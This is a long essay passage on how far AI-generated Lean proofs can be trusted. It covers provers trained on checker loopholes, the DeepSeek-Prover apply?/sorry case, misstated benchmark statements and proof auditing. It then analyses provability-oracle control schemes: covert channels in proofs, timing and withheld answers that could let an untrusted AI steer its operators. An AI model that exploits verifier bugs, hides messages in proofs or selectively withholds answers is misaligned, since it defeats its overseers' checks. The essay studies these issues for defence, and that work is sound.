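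Fast repairs reduce the danger from a bug once someone has reported it, and the Lean Language Reference promises more testing and more independent checkers, which should help to find bugs sooner. But an adversary can use a bug from the moment it finds it until the developers learn of it and repair it. Hulin, Kumar and Selsam all disclosed what they found, but when a model finds a bug during training and collects rewards for false proofs, the developers may never learn of it unless somebody examines what the model wrote.

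## What audits of AI-written formal proofs have found

In 2025, outsiders examined two published proofs by an AI model and found that both left out the main step. Lean had reported no errors, but its kernel had never checked either theorem. The model had probably learned to bypass the kernel during training, which rewarded every proof that appeared to pass. Audits of AI-written formal mathematics have also found a more common problem, in which the kernel correctly accepts a proof of a theorem other than the one intended.

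### How training turns a loophole into a habit

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained two models to write Lean proofs, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems. A proof received a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not. Training then made the model more likely to write proofs like those that scored above the average for the same problem.

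If a model happens to use a loophole in the checker once in every 1,000 attempts, about eight of the 8,192 attempts in a training round will use it. This matters little on an easy problem, where many valid proofs get the same reward, but on a hard problem the bad proof may be the only success among 32 attempts. The standard version of DeepSeek's training method weights each proof by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A lone success among 32 attempts therefore has a weight of about 5.6, compared with 1 for a success on a problem that the model solves half the time. As a result, training reinforces the loophole most strongly on the problems where valid proofs are rarest.

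A false success can also spread to later stages of training. DeepSeek added Lean-accepted proofs to the training examples for the next round. It also trained the smaller model on output from the larger model's reinforcement learning, then applied reinforcement learning to the smaller model. None of this requires the model to intend to deceive anyone.

A contributor to *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025), a discussion on the Lean forum, therefore advised laboratories to use the safest proof checking available during training. This would slow training, but laboratories would also lose time if they discovered, after spending most of their computing budget, that the model had learned to get invalid proofs accepted.

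### The DeepSeek-Prover case

Ren and colleagues at DeepSeek reported that their larger model had solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of formal statements from an American undergraduate competition. They also reported that the smaller model had unexpectedly solved 13 problems that the larger one hadn't, which brought the total to 62. Its proofs often used functions for cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of finite and infinite sets. They presented this as a skill that the model had discovered through reinforcement learning, and printed two of the proofs.

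Readers on the Lean forum soon became suspicious. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), Wang Jingting pointed out that both proofs used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. People use this tactic while drafting a proof to search Lean's library for a theorem that would settle the current goal. If it finds none, it fills the gap with the placeholder `sorry` so that the user can carry on.

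One of the two problems concerns an n × n table of numbers, each 1 or −1, whose rows are orthogonal. Two rows are orthogonal if the products of their matching entries add up to zero. The task is to show that if some a rows and b columns meet only in 1s, then ab ≤ n. The model's proof rewrites ab using cardinal numbers and then calls `apply?` on the inequality. It never uses the orthogonality of the rows, and the claim is false without it. For example, a 2 × 2 table of 1s has a = b = 2, so ab = 4, which is greater than n = 2.

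Lean normally warns users when a theorem relies on `sorry`. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, explain why it gave no warning here:

1. `apply?` inserted the placeholder without recording an error.
2. The cardinal numbers introduced a universe that didn't fit the theorem's declaration.
3. This mismatch stopped the elaborator before it sent the theorem to the kernel.
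4. The warning about `sorry` normally appears at that later stage, so the user never received it.

Lean 4.9.0, the version that DeepSeek used, printed no error. According to Rute, DeepSeek seems to have relied on a program that runs Lean and reads its messages, so the absence of an error counted as a proof.

Patrick Massot objected on the forum to calling this a soundness bug, since that term refers to the kernel. He was right about the term, but the error misleads someone who reads a list of solved problems, whatever it is called. The statement about the table is a true theorem with a known proof, so DeepSeek didn't report an unprovable statement in that case. This was luck, because `apply?` would have inserted the same placeholder if the inequality had been false.

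Rute counted at least three affected proofs. Two were PutnamBench solutions by the smaller model. Pietro Monticone had found the third in the validation half of miniF2F, a collection of 488 competition problems. DeepSeek also used that half for training, but the headline score of 88.9% was for the test half, so the third proof didn't affect it. The smaller model's 13 extra PutnamBench solutions were more doubtful, because Ren and colleagues had said that the model often used cardinal numbers. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the smaller model may have beaten the larger one on such problems because only it had learned to exploit `apply?`.

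Rute asked DeepSeek to check all its proofs again and report any changes to its scores. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, confirmed that he had the proofs and would verify each one. The abstract of *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a later paper on a rival system, gives the number of PutnamBench problems solved by the larger DeepSeek model as 47 instead of 49, without explaining the difference. The two proofs known to be faulty came from the smaller model, so they can't explain the larger model's lower score.

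DeepSeek could have caught the problem with a routine check of which axioms each theorem used, because Lean would have reported that the theorem didn't exist. A script that only searched the output for `sorry` would have missed this. A filter should instead require a list of axioms for the theorem and confirm that every axiom on it is allowed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that comparator doesn't address this bug, but its documented steps should catch it, because comparator looks for the theorem in the exported proof and wouldn't find it.

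Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Lean's developers had fixed the bug by version 4.20.0. The fix didn't change the model, which anyone can still download. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes an audit of proofs from the smaller DeepSeek model, published more than a year after the model's release. One proof tried several tactics and fell back on `apply?` when they failed. It passed a scan for the word `sorry`, but its list of axioms showed the placeholder, and the proof no longer compiled once the auditors removed `apply?`. Anyone who runs an old model with an old version of Lean can still get such proofs.

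### How developers certify their results

Most developers of AI provers rely on Lean's kernel, but they differ in what else they check and in who writes the statement to be proved. The usual standard is to allow only the three axioms that Lean's own library uses: the axiom of choice, the equality of equivalent statements, and a rule for treating related objects as equal.

When Harmonic, the company behind the AI prover Aristotle, announced its results on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, its proofs departed from this standard by using native evaluation. Niels Voss recounts in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) that Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and concluded that they were fine but a little scary, because they made the compiled code report internal errors. A careful expert can do this for a handful of proofs, but not for hundreds. In the same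 discussion, Boris Alexeev, who uses AI to formalize solutions to open problems, said he had published proofs with native evaluation without realizing it.

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a project to verify cryptographic code written in Rust. A program translates the code into Lean, and engineers write the theorems that the code should satisfy. An AI prover, either Aristotle or Aleph, then looks for proofs, and Lean's kernel checks any proof it finds. In February 2026, Aleph proved two theorems that the engineers had left with `sorry` in place of a proof. The engineers did the harder proofs about loops themselves.

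Klaus and colleagues conclude that the AI's output can't compromise soundness because the kernel checks every proof. The kernel bugs found two months later show that this conclusion is too strong when a prover might be looking for such bugs. Nothing suggests that Aleph's two proofs exploit a kernel bug, and anyone can recheck them, since the project has published its code and proofs.

Public leaderboards also use formal statements written by people. On Lean's leaderboard for AI formalization, each entry shows the formal statement and links to the proof if the developer has published it. Axiom Math's Axiom Prover led with 264 solved problems.

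OpenAI formalized all ten of its August results, but only about 42% of the main results in October's 722 manuscripts. For a formalized result, a reader can run a checker on the proof and then needs to confirm only that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. For the rest, a reader has to follow the whole argument. A checker catches mistakes in formal proofs like the sign error behind the three withdrawn manuscripts. But OpenAI also corrected statements and hypotheses in some of the other manuscripts, and a checker can't detect those errors.

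### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 formal problems. Let M be the set of numbers a² + 1 and N the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are any positive whole numbers. The problem is to show that N contains every number in M and at least one other number. This is true because b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1.

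The formal version uses Lean's type of natural numbers, which has no negative values. When a subtraction would give a negative result, Lean returns 0, so 1 − 4 = 0. This changes N:

| b | b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | The same expression in Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 17 | 17 |

The numbers in M are 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. In the Lean version, the smallest number in N is 5, so N doesn't contain 2. This makes the formal statement false, although it looks almost exactly like the correct one.

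An error like this makes a problem impossible, which is unfair to the prover but doesn't mislead anyone who relies on the filter, because a sound checker will never accept a proof. Errors that make a theorem *easier* are more dangerous. An early version of CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems, contained one in a problem about an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N, where N is greater than 2ⁿ for some positive whole number n. To express "shortest", the formalizer wrote that no number smaller than N is a period of the word. But Lean counts 0 as a period of every word, because shifting a word by 0 places doesn't change it, and 0 is smaller than N, so no word can meet this condition.

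No word can therefore satisfy the hypothesis, so any conclusion follows from it, including a false one. A prover only has to show that 0 is a period, and the kernel will accept the proof. CombiBench's developers have since corrected the statement.

A formal theorem can also be true and useful but cover less than its description suggests. Klaus and colleagues describe one of Aleph's two theorems as showing that a function's result never exceeds the distance to a target. The function takes an optional input, and the Lean statement they print covers only the case where this input is absent. The omission is harmless here because supplying the input can only make the result smaller, but readers can learn this only by comparing the Lean statement with the code.

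### How common misstatements are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched five popular collections of Lean problems for such errors. They wrote programs that look for suspicious patterns, such as a subtraction of natural numbers or a division by something that might be zero. When a program finds one, it tries to prove that the pattern is harmless and reports it only if the proof attempt fails. Other programs look for numbers that make a theorem false, or for hypotheses that can never hold.

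The search covered 13 versions of the five collections, with 10,318 entries in all, and produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, and many will turn out to be harmless. For 398 findings, the programs proved that the statement has a defect. The same problem can appear in several versions of a collection, and a single statement can trigger several warnings, so these figures aren't error rates.

| Collection | Entries | Findings | Proven defects |
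|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full version | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original version | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet, corrected version | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

ProverBench, which DeepSeek released with its prover, has by far the highest proportion of proven defects. Its findings include 199 that concern the use of axioms. If a file declares a problem's statement as an axiom, a prover can "solve" the problem by citing it. A prover can do the same if the statement has `sorry` in place of a proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend a Lean command called `proof_wanted`, which checks that a statement makes sense but doesn't let anyone cite it.

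They also measured how much these defects affect scores. Two AI provers solved none of 20 problems that were unprovable as written. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. On ProofNet, the provers' success rates fell after people repaired statements that were too weak. Because unprovable statements lower scores and overly weak ones raise them, the two effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the statements are right.

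Unfaithful formal statements distort results more on a list of open problems than on a set of exam questions. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 formal statements are much easier than the problems they represent. If an AI system can prove 90% of the easy statements but only 1% of the faithful ones, it will prove 18 easy statements and about 10 faithful ones. Nearly two-thirds of its announced solutions would then be to the wrong problem, even though 98% of the formal statements were faithful.

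Volunteers have collected and partly formalized the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and some of them have turned out to be misstated. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the AI system Aristotle solved problem 124 on its own by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Work on the same collection exposed missing hypotheses in problem 56, and the formal version of problem 480 required m to be nonzero when it should have required n to be. Alexeev's system, which combined ChatGPT with Aristotle, formalized solutions to about ten problems. That is too few to estimate how often AI "solutions" rest on a misstatement, but Alexeev, who has seen many of them, thinks misstatement is the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

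### When the display misleads

Even a careful reader of the statement may not be looking at the theorem that the kernel accepted. The kernel works with formulas stored as data, and another program turns them into text. If two different formulas print the same way, a person can't tell which one the system has proved.

Freek Wiedijk named this problem *Pollack-inconsistency* in a 2012 paper, after Randy Pollack, who had written about what it takes to believe a machine-checked proof. A system is Pollack-inconsistent, roughly speaking, if it can prove a theorem whose printed form reads as a contradiction. Its logic may be perfectly consistent. For example, suppose a system lets users give a new constant any name they like. Someone could define a constant that means "true" and name it `0 = 1`. The system can prove this constant, and it will then display

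⊢ 0 = 1.

The two-line Lean trick that changed the meaning of the plus sign works in the same way.

Wiedijk showed that many proof assistants had this weakness and proposed a simple test. After a system prints a formula, it should read the text back in and compare the result with the original. If the two differ, it should print the formula again with more detail, such as the type of each variable. A system that always passes this test can't print two different formulas the same way.

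The test doesn't help if the reader and the system interpret the same text differently. In the FormalMath example, Lean prints b² − 4b + 5 and would read it back correctly, but mathematicians misunderstand it because they expect ordinary subtraction.

### Auditing a formal proof

Mark Adams proposed a general auditing procedure in a 2016 paper, *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*. He argued that mathematicians had accepted several large formal proofs without an agreed process for checking them independently, and he used the Flyspeck proof of the Kepler conjecture as his main example. In his approach, the auditor runs the proof through a separate trusted checker instead of reading it, then reviews the final theorem, the definitions it depends on, and the axioms. Adams's own small theorem prover, HOL Zero, suited this because he had designed it to display formulas unambiguously.

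A huge proof can be manageable to audit if its statement is short. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but the theorem involves only whole numbers, addition, powers and equality. An auditor can read the statement in a minute and leave the rest to the checkers. Theorems in specialized fields are harder to audit because their statements may depend on hundreds of definitions, any of which could be wrong. Joseph Myers noted in Rute's discussion of standards that Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems in Lean, had more than 4,000 lines of supporting material that was not yet in Lean's main library.

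Auditors have several ways to catch a misstated theorem, and each leaves something unchecked.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted person writes the statement before the search begins | The prover replacing the theorem with an easier one | That person making a mistake |
| Experts review the definitions | Familiar names with the wrong meaning | Reviewers overlooking unusual cases |
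| Someone proves test lemmas about the definitions | Definitions that fail in simple cases | Errors in cases that nobody tests |
| A prover looks for a counterexample or a contradiction in the hypotheses | False statements and impossible conditions | True statements that are too weak |
| Lean lists the axioms | Gaps in the proof and added assumptions | Any error in the statement or its definitions |

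A test lemma is a small theorem that should obviously hold if a definition is right. For the FormalMath problem, a formalizer could have tried to prove that N contains 1 when b = 2, which is true in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean would have rejected every attempt. For the CombiBench problem, they could have tried to prove that some word satisfies the hypotheses. The word that repeats "aab" forever should qualify when n = 1 because its shortest period is 3, but the proof would have failed at the period 0.

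AI provers can do some of this work. Rute recommended that DeepSeek use its own model to look for problems that were false or had contradictory hypotheses. Language models can also compare a formal statement with the original problem, but they do so unreliably. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems, asking about six kinds of error for each. It caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. It could still save experts time by leaving them fewer statements to examine closely. Letting it approve statements by itself would be unsafe, particularly since it was much worse at detecting mistranslations than missing conditions.

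The best protection against a prover that looks for loopholes is to have a trusted person write the formal statement in advance, which is easiest for a famous conjecture. Many people can examine the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for several years before anybody claims a proof. Timothy Chow, another contributor to Rute's discussion, pointed out that an ordinary theorem in a preprint is much harder to deal with. Even if the author is honest and helpful, the average referee will struggle to confirm that the Lean theorem matches the one in the text.

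This difficulty arises hundreds of times in OpenAI's October release. A kernel can check all the formal proofs, so that step requires no knowledge of the subject. But a reviewer has to understand both the field and Lean to confirm that a formal statement matches its manuscript, and few people understand both.

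## Revealing the proofs or only the list of theorems

A reviewer can compare a formal statement with a manuscript without seeing the proof, so a filter could publish only a list of the theorems proved. LCF systems discard proofs to save memory, but a filter might also withhold a proof because it contains a company's trade secret, shows attackers how to break into a program, or could carry a message hidden by an untrusted AI. However, readers who see only the list can't recheck the proofs, so they have to rely on whichever checker ran.

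### What people do with a published proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, left out a conventional write-up because it would have been unreadable. MIT Technology Review's *Are computers ready to solve this notoriously unwieldy math problem?* (2021) mentions a 200-terabyte proof from 2016, by the computer scientist Marijn Heule, that only machines could read.

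Publishing the code was still worthwhile because it let other people run their own checks, which they couldn't have done if Alpöge had announced only the theorem. The organizations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof the next day, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Two tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and separate checkers accepted the exported proof. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) says Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files and ran further checkers. Nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in about three. Lean4Lean reached its computation limit on five files, but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks, according to Techno-Science's *An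 AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). None of these people had to understand the argument or trust Anthropic.

Mathematicians also want to learn from a proof. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told reporters that he found it "slightly unsatisfying" that this one came from an AI, and that nobody fully understands it yet. Techno-Science reports that researchers are trying to turn the code into shorter explanations, which they couldn't do if they had only the list of theorems.

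Sometimes a proof is more useful than just knowing whether a statement is true. In the summer of 2026, Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* notes that the counterexample was short enough for a single post on X. Anyone who knows some algebra can check it without a proof assistant. A list of theorems would have included only the fact that the conjecture is false, without the counterexample.

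### Yudkowsky's provability oracle

The case for withholding proofs comes mainly from people who worry about an AI that is much cleverer than its users and may want to harm them. Yudkowsky presents it as a dialogue in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to manipulate whoever reads the answers. Alice seals the AI in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, then limits its answers to a few bits, then controls when they arrive. In her final design, people choose the theorems in advance and the AI sends proofs in ZF set theory to a verifier, which outputs 0 or 1 and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this might work.

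For a statement s that people have chosen, the possible results are:

| Does s have a proof? | The AI submits a valid proof | The AI submits anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0 |
| No | Impossible | 0 |

If s has no proof, nothing the AI submits can produce a 1. But the AI can withhold a proof it has found, so a 0 doesn't show that s is unprovable. Users who want to know whether s is false have to put "not s" on the list as well.

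All of this depends on a sound verifier. If the verifier has a soundness bug, the otherwise impossible case can occur, and the AI can choose the answer to every question. A bug that lets the AI use its file to take control of the verifier's memory could be even worse, because the output might no longer be limited to 0 and 1.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* extends the idea beyond theorems to any problem whose positive answers come with a certificate that a computer can check quickly. A proof is one kind of certificate, and a timetable without clashes is another. A checker verifies the certificate, discards it, and outputs one bit. The essay warns against looking at the certificate, because there may be many valid ones and the AI would have chosen which to provide. Earlier, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggested allowing only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined",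 and Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* described a filter that reports only whether the AI has found a solution.

### Counting the bits an AI can send

If an AI can choose among M outputs, its choice can carry at most log₂ M bits of information. A character of plain English text usually takes up eight bits.

Suppose people choose twenty statements, and twelve of them are provable. The verifier outputs 0 for the other eight whatever the AI does. If the AI can prove all twelve, it can give or withhold each proof, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible lists. The list it produces therefore carries at most 12 bits, which isn't enough for two ASCII characters.

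Now suppose the AI can prove every one of a million statements and picks twenty to report. It has a million options for the first, 999,999 for the second, and so on, which makes about 10¹²⁰ ordered lists. If the filter sorts the list before publishing it, the order doesn't matter, and we have to divide by the 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways of arranging twenty statements. In bits, this gives

log₂ 10¹²⁰ − log₂ 20! ≈ 398.63 − 61.08 = 337.55,

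or 337 complete bits. That is about 42 characters, enough for a web address. If the filter publishes the statements in whatever order the AI submits them, the order adds about 61 bits. Sorting the list removes those bits and costs nothing.

The number of statements matters as well as who chooses them. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372. If those were all the problems the model could solve, a list of answers without proofs could have carried at most 372 bits.

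A proof carries far more. A 50-kilobyte file has 50,000 × 8 = 400,000 bits, enough for about 50,000 characters of text. The AI can't choose all of them freely, since the file has to prove the theorem, but it may come close. Comments in a Lean file can say anything. Even the toy system leaves plenty of room, as this proof of p → p shows:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p → ((B → p) → p) | Axiom 1 |
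| 2 | (p → ((B → p) → p)) → ((p → (B → p)) → (p → p)) | Axiom 2 |
| 3 | (p → (B → p)) → (p → p) | Modus ponens from lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | p → (B → p) | Axiom 1 |
| 5 | p → p | Modus ponens from lines 4 and 3 |

The proof is valid whatever formula replaces B. If B is a chain of 1,000 letters joined by arrows, the AI can spell out a message of 1,000 letters, and the checker will accept the proof.

Real proofs are much larger. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge's archive contains about 239 million bytes, which is roughly 1.9 billion bits. Nobody has suggested that the archive contains a hidden message, but no reader could rule one out.

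These figures limit the length of a message but not its effect. Even a single bit can do harm if people have decided to take drastic action when the answer is yes. Still, it is much easier to think through every consequence of 4,096 possible lists than of a long document written by something cleverer than the reader.

### Timing and silence

The count of 12 bits doesn't include the timing of the answers. If the AI can trigger an output at any second of the day, a single yes has 86,400 possible arrival times, which adds about 16.4 bits, more than the whole list of twenty fixed statements could carry. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano's filter accepts messages for, say, ten minutes and always reports after exactly ten minutes. This removes the timing channel, but it loses any proof that takes longer and makes users wait the full ten minutes for those that don't. A filter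 for harder problems could set a deadline of a month.

Withheld proofs are harder to prevent, because a filter can't force an AI to reveal a proof. Suppose a laboratory is deciding between two designs for a new AI system and asks about ten lemmas for each. The AI could prove the lemmas for the design it prefers and ignore the rest. Every yes would be correct, but the laboratory might still choose the design the AI preferred. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* calls this a potentially fatal obstacle and offers two partial remedies. People could give problems to several AIs and stop using any that seemed to be holding back, but they could only recognize this if they knew how hard each problem was. They could also decide in advance which question to ask after each possible answer, so that silence couldn't lead them to a plan they hadn't considered, but this requires them to think of a good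 plan without the AI.

Christiano instead tried to discourage silence by rewarding an AI that supplies a proof and punishing one that doesn't. An AI that cares enough about the reward should then answer whenever it can. Some readers replied that AIs in separate boxes might cooperate without communicating, by predicting one another's choices. Christiano later added a note saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

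Users could also include some statements that they have already proved but never published. If the AI leaves many of these unanswered, it is either weaker than the users thought or withholding proofs. The test fails if the AI can recognize the planted statements. For that reason, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends waiting until the AI has answered and then choosing at random which answers to test. This works well for finding wrong answers but badly for finding withheld proofs, since somebody would have to prove the unanswered statement to show that the AI could have done so.

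### Are yes-or-no answers useful?

Bob objects that the final design is useless. Arbital's *Safe but useless* compares the oracle to a pair of scissors with foam rubber around the blades, which can't hurt anyone but can cut only clay. In the dialogue, Bob asks how knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is provable would save the world. He concedes that the oracle might put some fields decades ahead. But researchers at MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works on AI safety, rarely know exactly which theorem they need, and most of their work is finding it. Bob guesses that the oracle would have put their field ahead by a week or a month.

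Bob is asking whether the oracle could prevent a catastrophe caused by other AI systems. An oracle could fail to meet that very high standard and still be well worth building.

Mathematicians can benefit from learning that a statement is provable, even without seeing the proof. Many published theorems have the form "if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, then X". A reliable report that the hypothesis is provable would establish every such X at once, by modus ponens. But the report could not do everything that a published proof would. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, expects a correct *and understood* proof to complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics that researchers have so far connected only in part. *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, in The Indian Express, describes an October 2026 lecture in which Terence Tao said that solving problems is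 only a means to other ends in mathematics, and that optimizing for it alone now harms the field.

Software verification is a better use for the oracle, because engineers often want only the verdict. Suppose they have written a program that controls access to medical records, along with a formal specification of who may see what. They already know which theorem they need, namely that the program meets the specification. If the verifier outputs 1, they can install the program without seeing the proof. That output is a single bit, whereas a proof can take up billions. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* gives the size of the exported Lean proofs about Cedar, a language for writing access rules, as 728.6 megabytes, or nearly six billion bits.

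Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that such verification would be very valuable for security and critical infrastructure. They also say that it is easy to specify formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That claim seems too optimistic, considering how often people misstate much simpler competition problems. A 0 would also frustrate the engineers, who couldn't tell from it whether the program has a flaw, let alone where.

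Their proposal goes further than the oracle, because they want AI systems to write the programs too. A program written by an untrusted AI is a long message that runs on people's computers, and a proof rules out only the behavior that the specification forbids. Letting the AI suggest theorems, which is Alice's last idea in the dialogue, raises the same difficulty. Bob replies that the AI would then have a rich output channel again, and could use it to influence how people design the next AI. He is right about the channel, since a statement of 1,000 characters can carry up to 8,000 bits.

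People can still get some help finding theorems if they or a trusted program write a long list of candidates and the AI picks from it. Each choice from a million statements carries about 20 bits, a tiny fraction of what the AI could send by writing its own statement. This suits problems whose candidates have a regular form, such as all equations up to a certain length. It wouldn't help MIRI much, because the missing statement would probably use a concept nobody has defined yet.

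Restricting the output also makes sense only if people don't communicate with the same AI in other ways. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, and OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts that its model had written, so withholding the Lean files would hardly have reduced how much information either system could pass to people.

### What is lost when nobody keeps the proofs

On July 28, 2026, Lean's developers repaired the bug in nested inductive types. If a provability oracle built on Lean's official kernel had already answered yes to 1,000 questions, and its operators had destroyed every proof, they would have had no way to find out which answers, if any, depended on the bug.

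In the advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, published five days later, Brossard (2026) told organizations that use Lean for security-critical verification to recheck their existing proofs with the repaired kernel. He pointed out that people may use formal proofs to certify aircraft software and cryptographic devices, and that they couldn't rely on affected proofs until they had rechecked them. Anyone who has kept the proofs can do this quickly, since Lean's kernel can check all of Mathlib in under an hour. Lean's developers repaired more soundness bugs in August, so a careful organization would have had to recheck its archive several times that summer.

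The oracle's operators could only ask the AI to prove everything again. Searching for a proof usually takes far more computation than checking one, and they might have retired the model by then. A second run of the twenty fixed statements would also give the AI another chance to stay silent, through which it could send up to 12 more bits.

Destroying proofs also makes it harder to discover the bug. Suppose the statement "the Collatz conjecture is false" had been on the oracle's list, and the AI had submitted a file like the one that Ramana Kumar produced. The verifier would have output 1. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that computers had confirmed the conjecture for every starting number up to nearly 300 billion billion, and most mathematicians believe it. They would therefore have been suspicious of the result, but they would have had no file to examine. Because Kumar published his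 file, other people could trace the problem to the kernel within three days. The Lean Kernel Arena now includes a test based on this exploit, so the false proof also helps people writing new checkers.

A filter that allowed native evaluation would have reported Fermat's Last Theorem on the basis of the false proof. Readers who saw only the list of theorems would have noticed nothing odd, because the theorem is true. Anyone who saw the proof, which according to Trail of Bits "clearly doesn't make any sense", would have known at once that something was wrong with the checker.

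### Policies between publishing and destroying

An operator can keep the proofs without showing them to everybody. The table compares the main options.

| Policy | Who can check the proof again? | What can the AI communicate to readers? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the proof as written | Anyone | Anything that fits in a valid proof |
| Publish it in a standard form | Anyone | Its choice among different arguments |
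| Show it only to machines | The operator, with approved checkers | The theorem list |
| Hold it in escrow | The keeper, under agreed conditions | The theorem list, until somebody releases the proof |
| Destroy it | Nobody | The theorem list |

To put a proof into a standard form, a trusted program deletes the comments, renames the variables in a fixed way, sorts the lemmas and removes those that the proof doesn't use. It can also replace arbitrary formulas, such as B in the proof of p → p, with a fixed choice such as p. A mistake in this program can't make a false theorem look proved as long as an ordinary checker examines the rewritten proof. At worst, the program breaks a valid proof or leaves part of a message in place.

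Some choices will remain, because a theorem can have proofs that differ in substance. If a proof has 100 lemmas and the AI has two arguments for each, its choices can carry 100 bits. That is far fewer than 400,000, but no program can recognize every pair of arguments that differ only to carry a message.

In theory, the operator could remove the choice by accepting only the shortest proof, or the first in alphabetical order if several are equally short. Christiano described how to extract this proof through yes-or-no questions. The operator asks whether there is a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the AI provides one. The operator then determines the contents one bit at a time by asking whether some proof of that length begins with 0, then with 00 or 10 depending on the previous answer, and so on. In total, this takes about two questions per bit. Christiano says that a cleverer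 method needs only about 80 questions for a proof of length one trillion.

In this procedure, a "no" means only that the AI didn't produce a proof. An AI that wants to send a message can therefore withhold the short proofs until the questions reach a longer one that contains the message. To prevent this, the operator has to establish that no shorter proof exists. Once the operator has a proof to compare against, this is a finite search, but Tegmark and Omohundro note that the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. For a 50-kilobyte proof, there are about 2⁴⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ shorter files, a number with more than 120,000 digits. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* suggests an interactive proof instead, in which the AI convinces the verifier by answering a series of partly random questions. In principle this could show that no shorter proof exists without listing all the candidates,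 but the essay says nobody knows how much extra work the AI would have to do. Requiring the shortest proof is therefore impractical for now.

Letting only machines read the proofs is easier. The operator runs several checkers in a sealed environment, keeps the files there, and publishes a theorem if all the checkers accept its proof. The operator shouldn't publish each checker's verdict, because some valid proofs use features that only some checkers support, and the AI could choose which checkers accept its proof. With five checkers there are 32 possible patterns of verdicts, so a single theorem could carry five bits instead of one.

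Keeping the proofs sealed is different from publishing a proof too long for people to read. Once 17 million lines are public, anyone can search them for a hidden message, including other AI systems that the message might be meant for. If the operator keeps the proofs sealed, outsiders have to trust the operator to run the checks honestly. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, are one way to reduce the need for that trust.

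Escrow is a simpler way. The operator deposits each proof with an independent organization, which keeps it confidential and opens it only under conditions agreed in advance. They might agree to release a proof that reveals a security flaw only after the software company has repaired the flaw. The operator also publishes a short fingerprint of the file, computed from its contents, so that nobody can swap the file later. The AI can control a few bits of this fingerprint by trying a million versions of a proof and submitting the one whose fingerprint begins with the 20 bits it wants. The operator can prevent this by adding random data to the file before computing the fingerprint.

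The keeper could lose the files or leak them, and confidentiality makes outsiders less likely to notice a nonsensical proof. But after a bug like the one in July, the keeper could recheck the whole archive with the repaired kernel and publish the names of any theorems whose proofs failed, without revealing any proofs.

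## Convincing others that a proof exists without showing it

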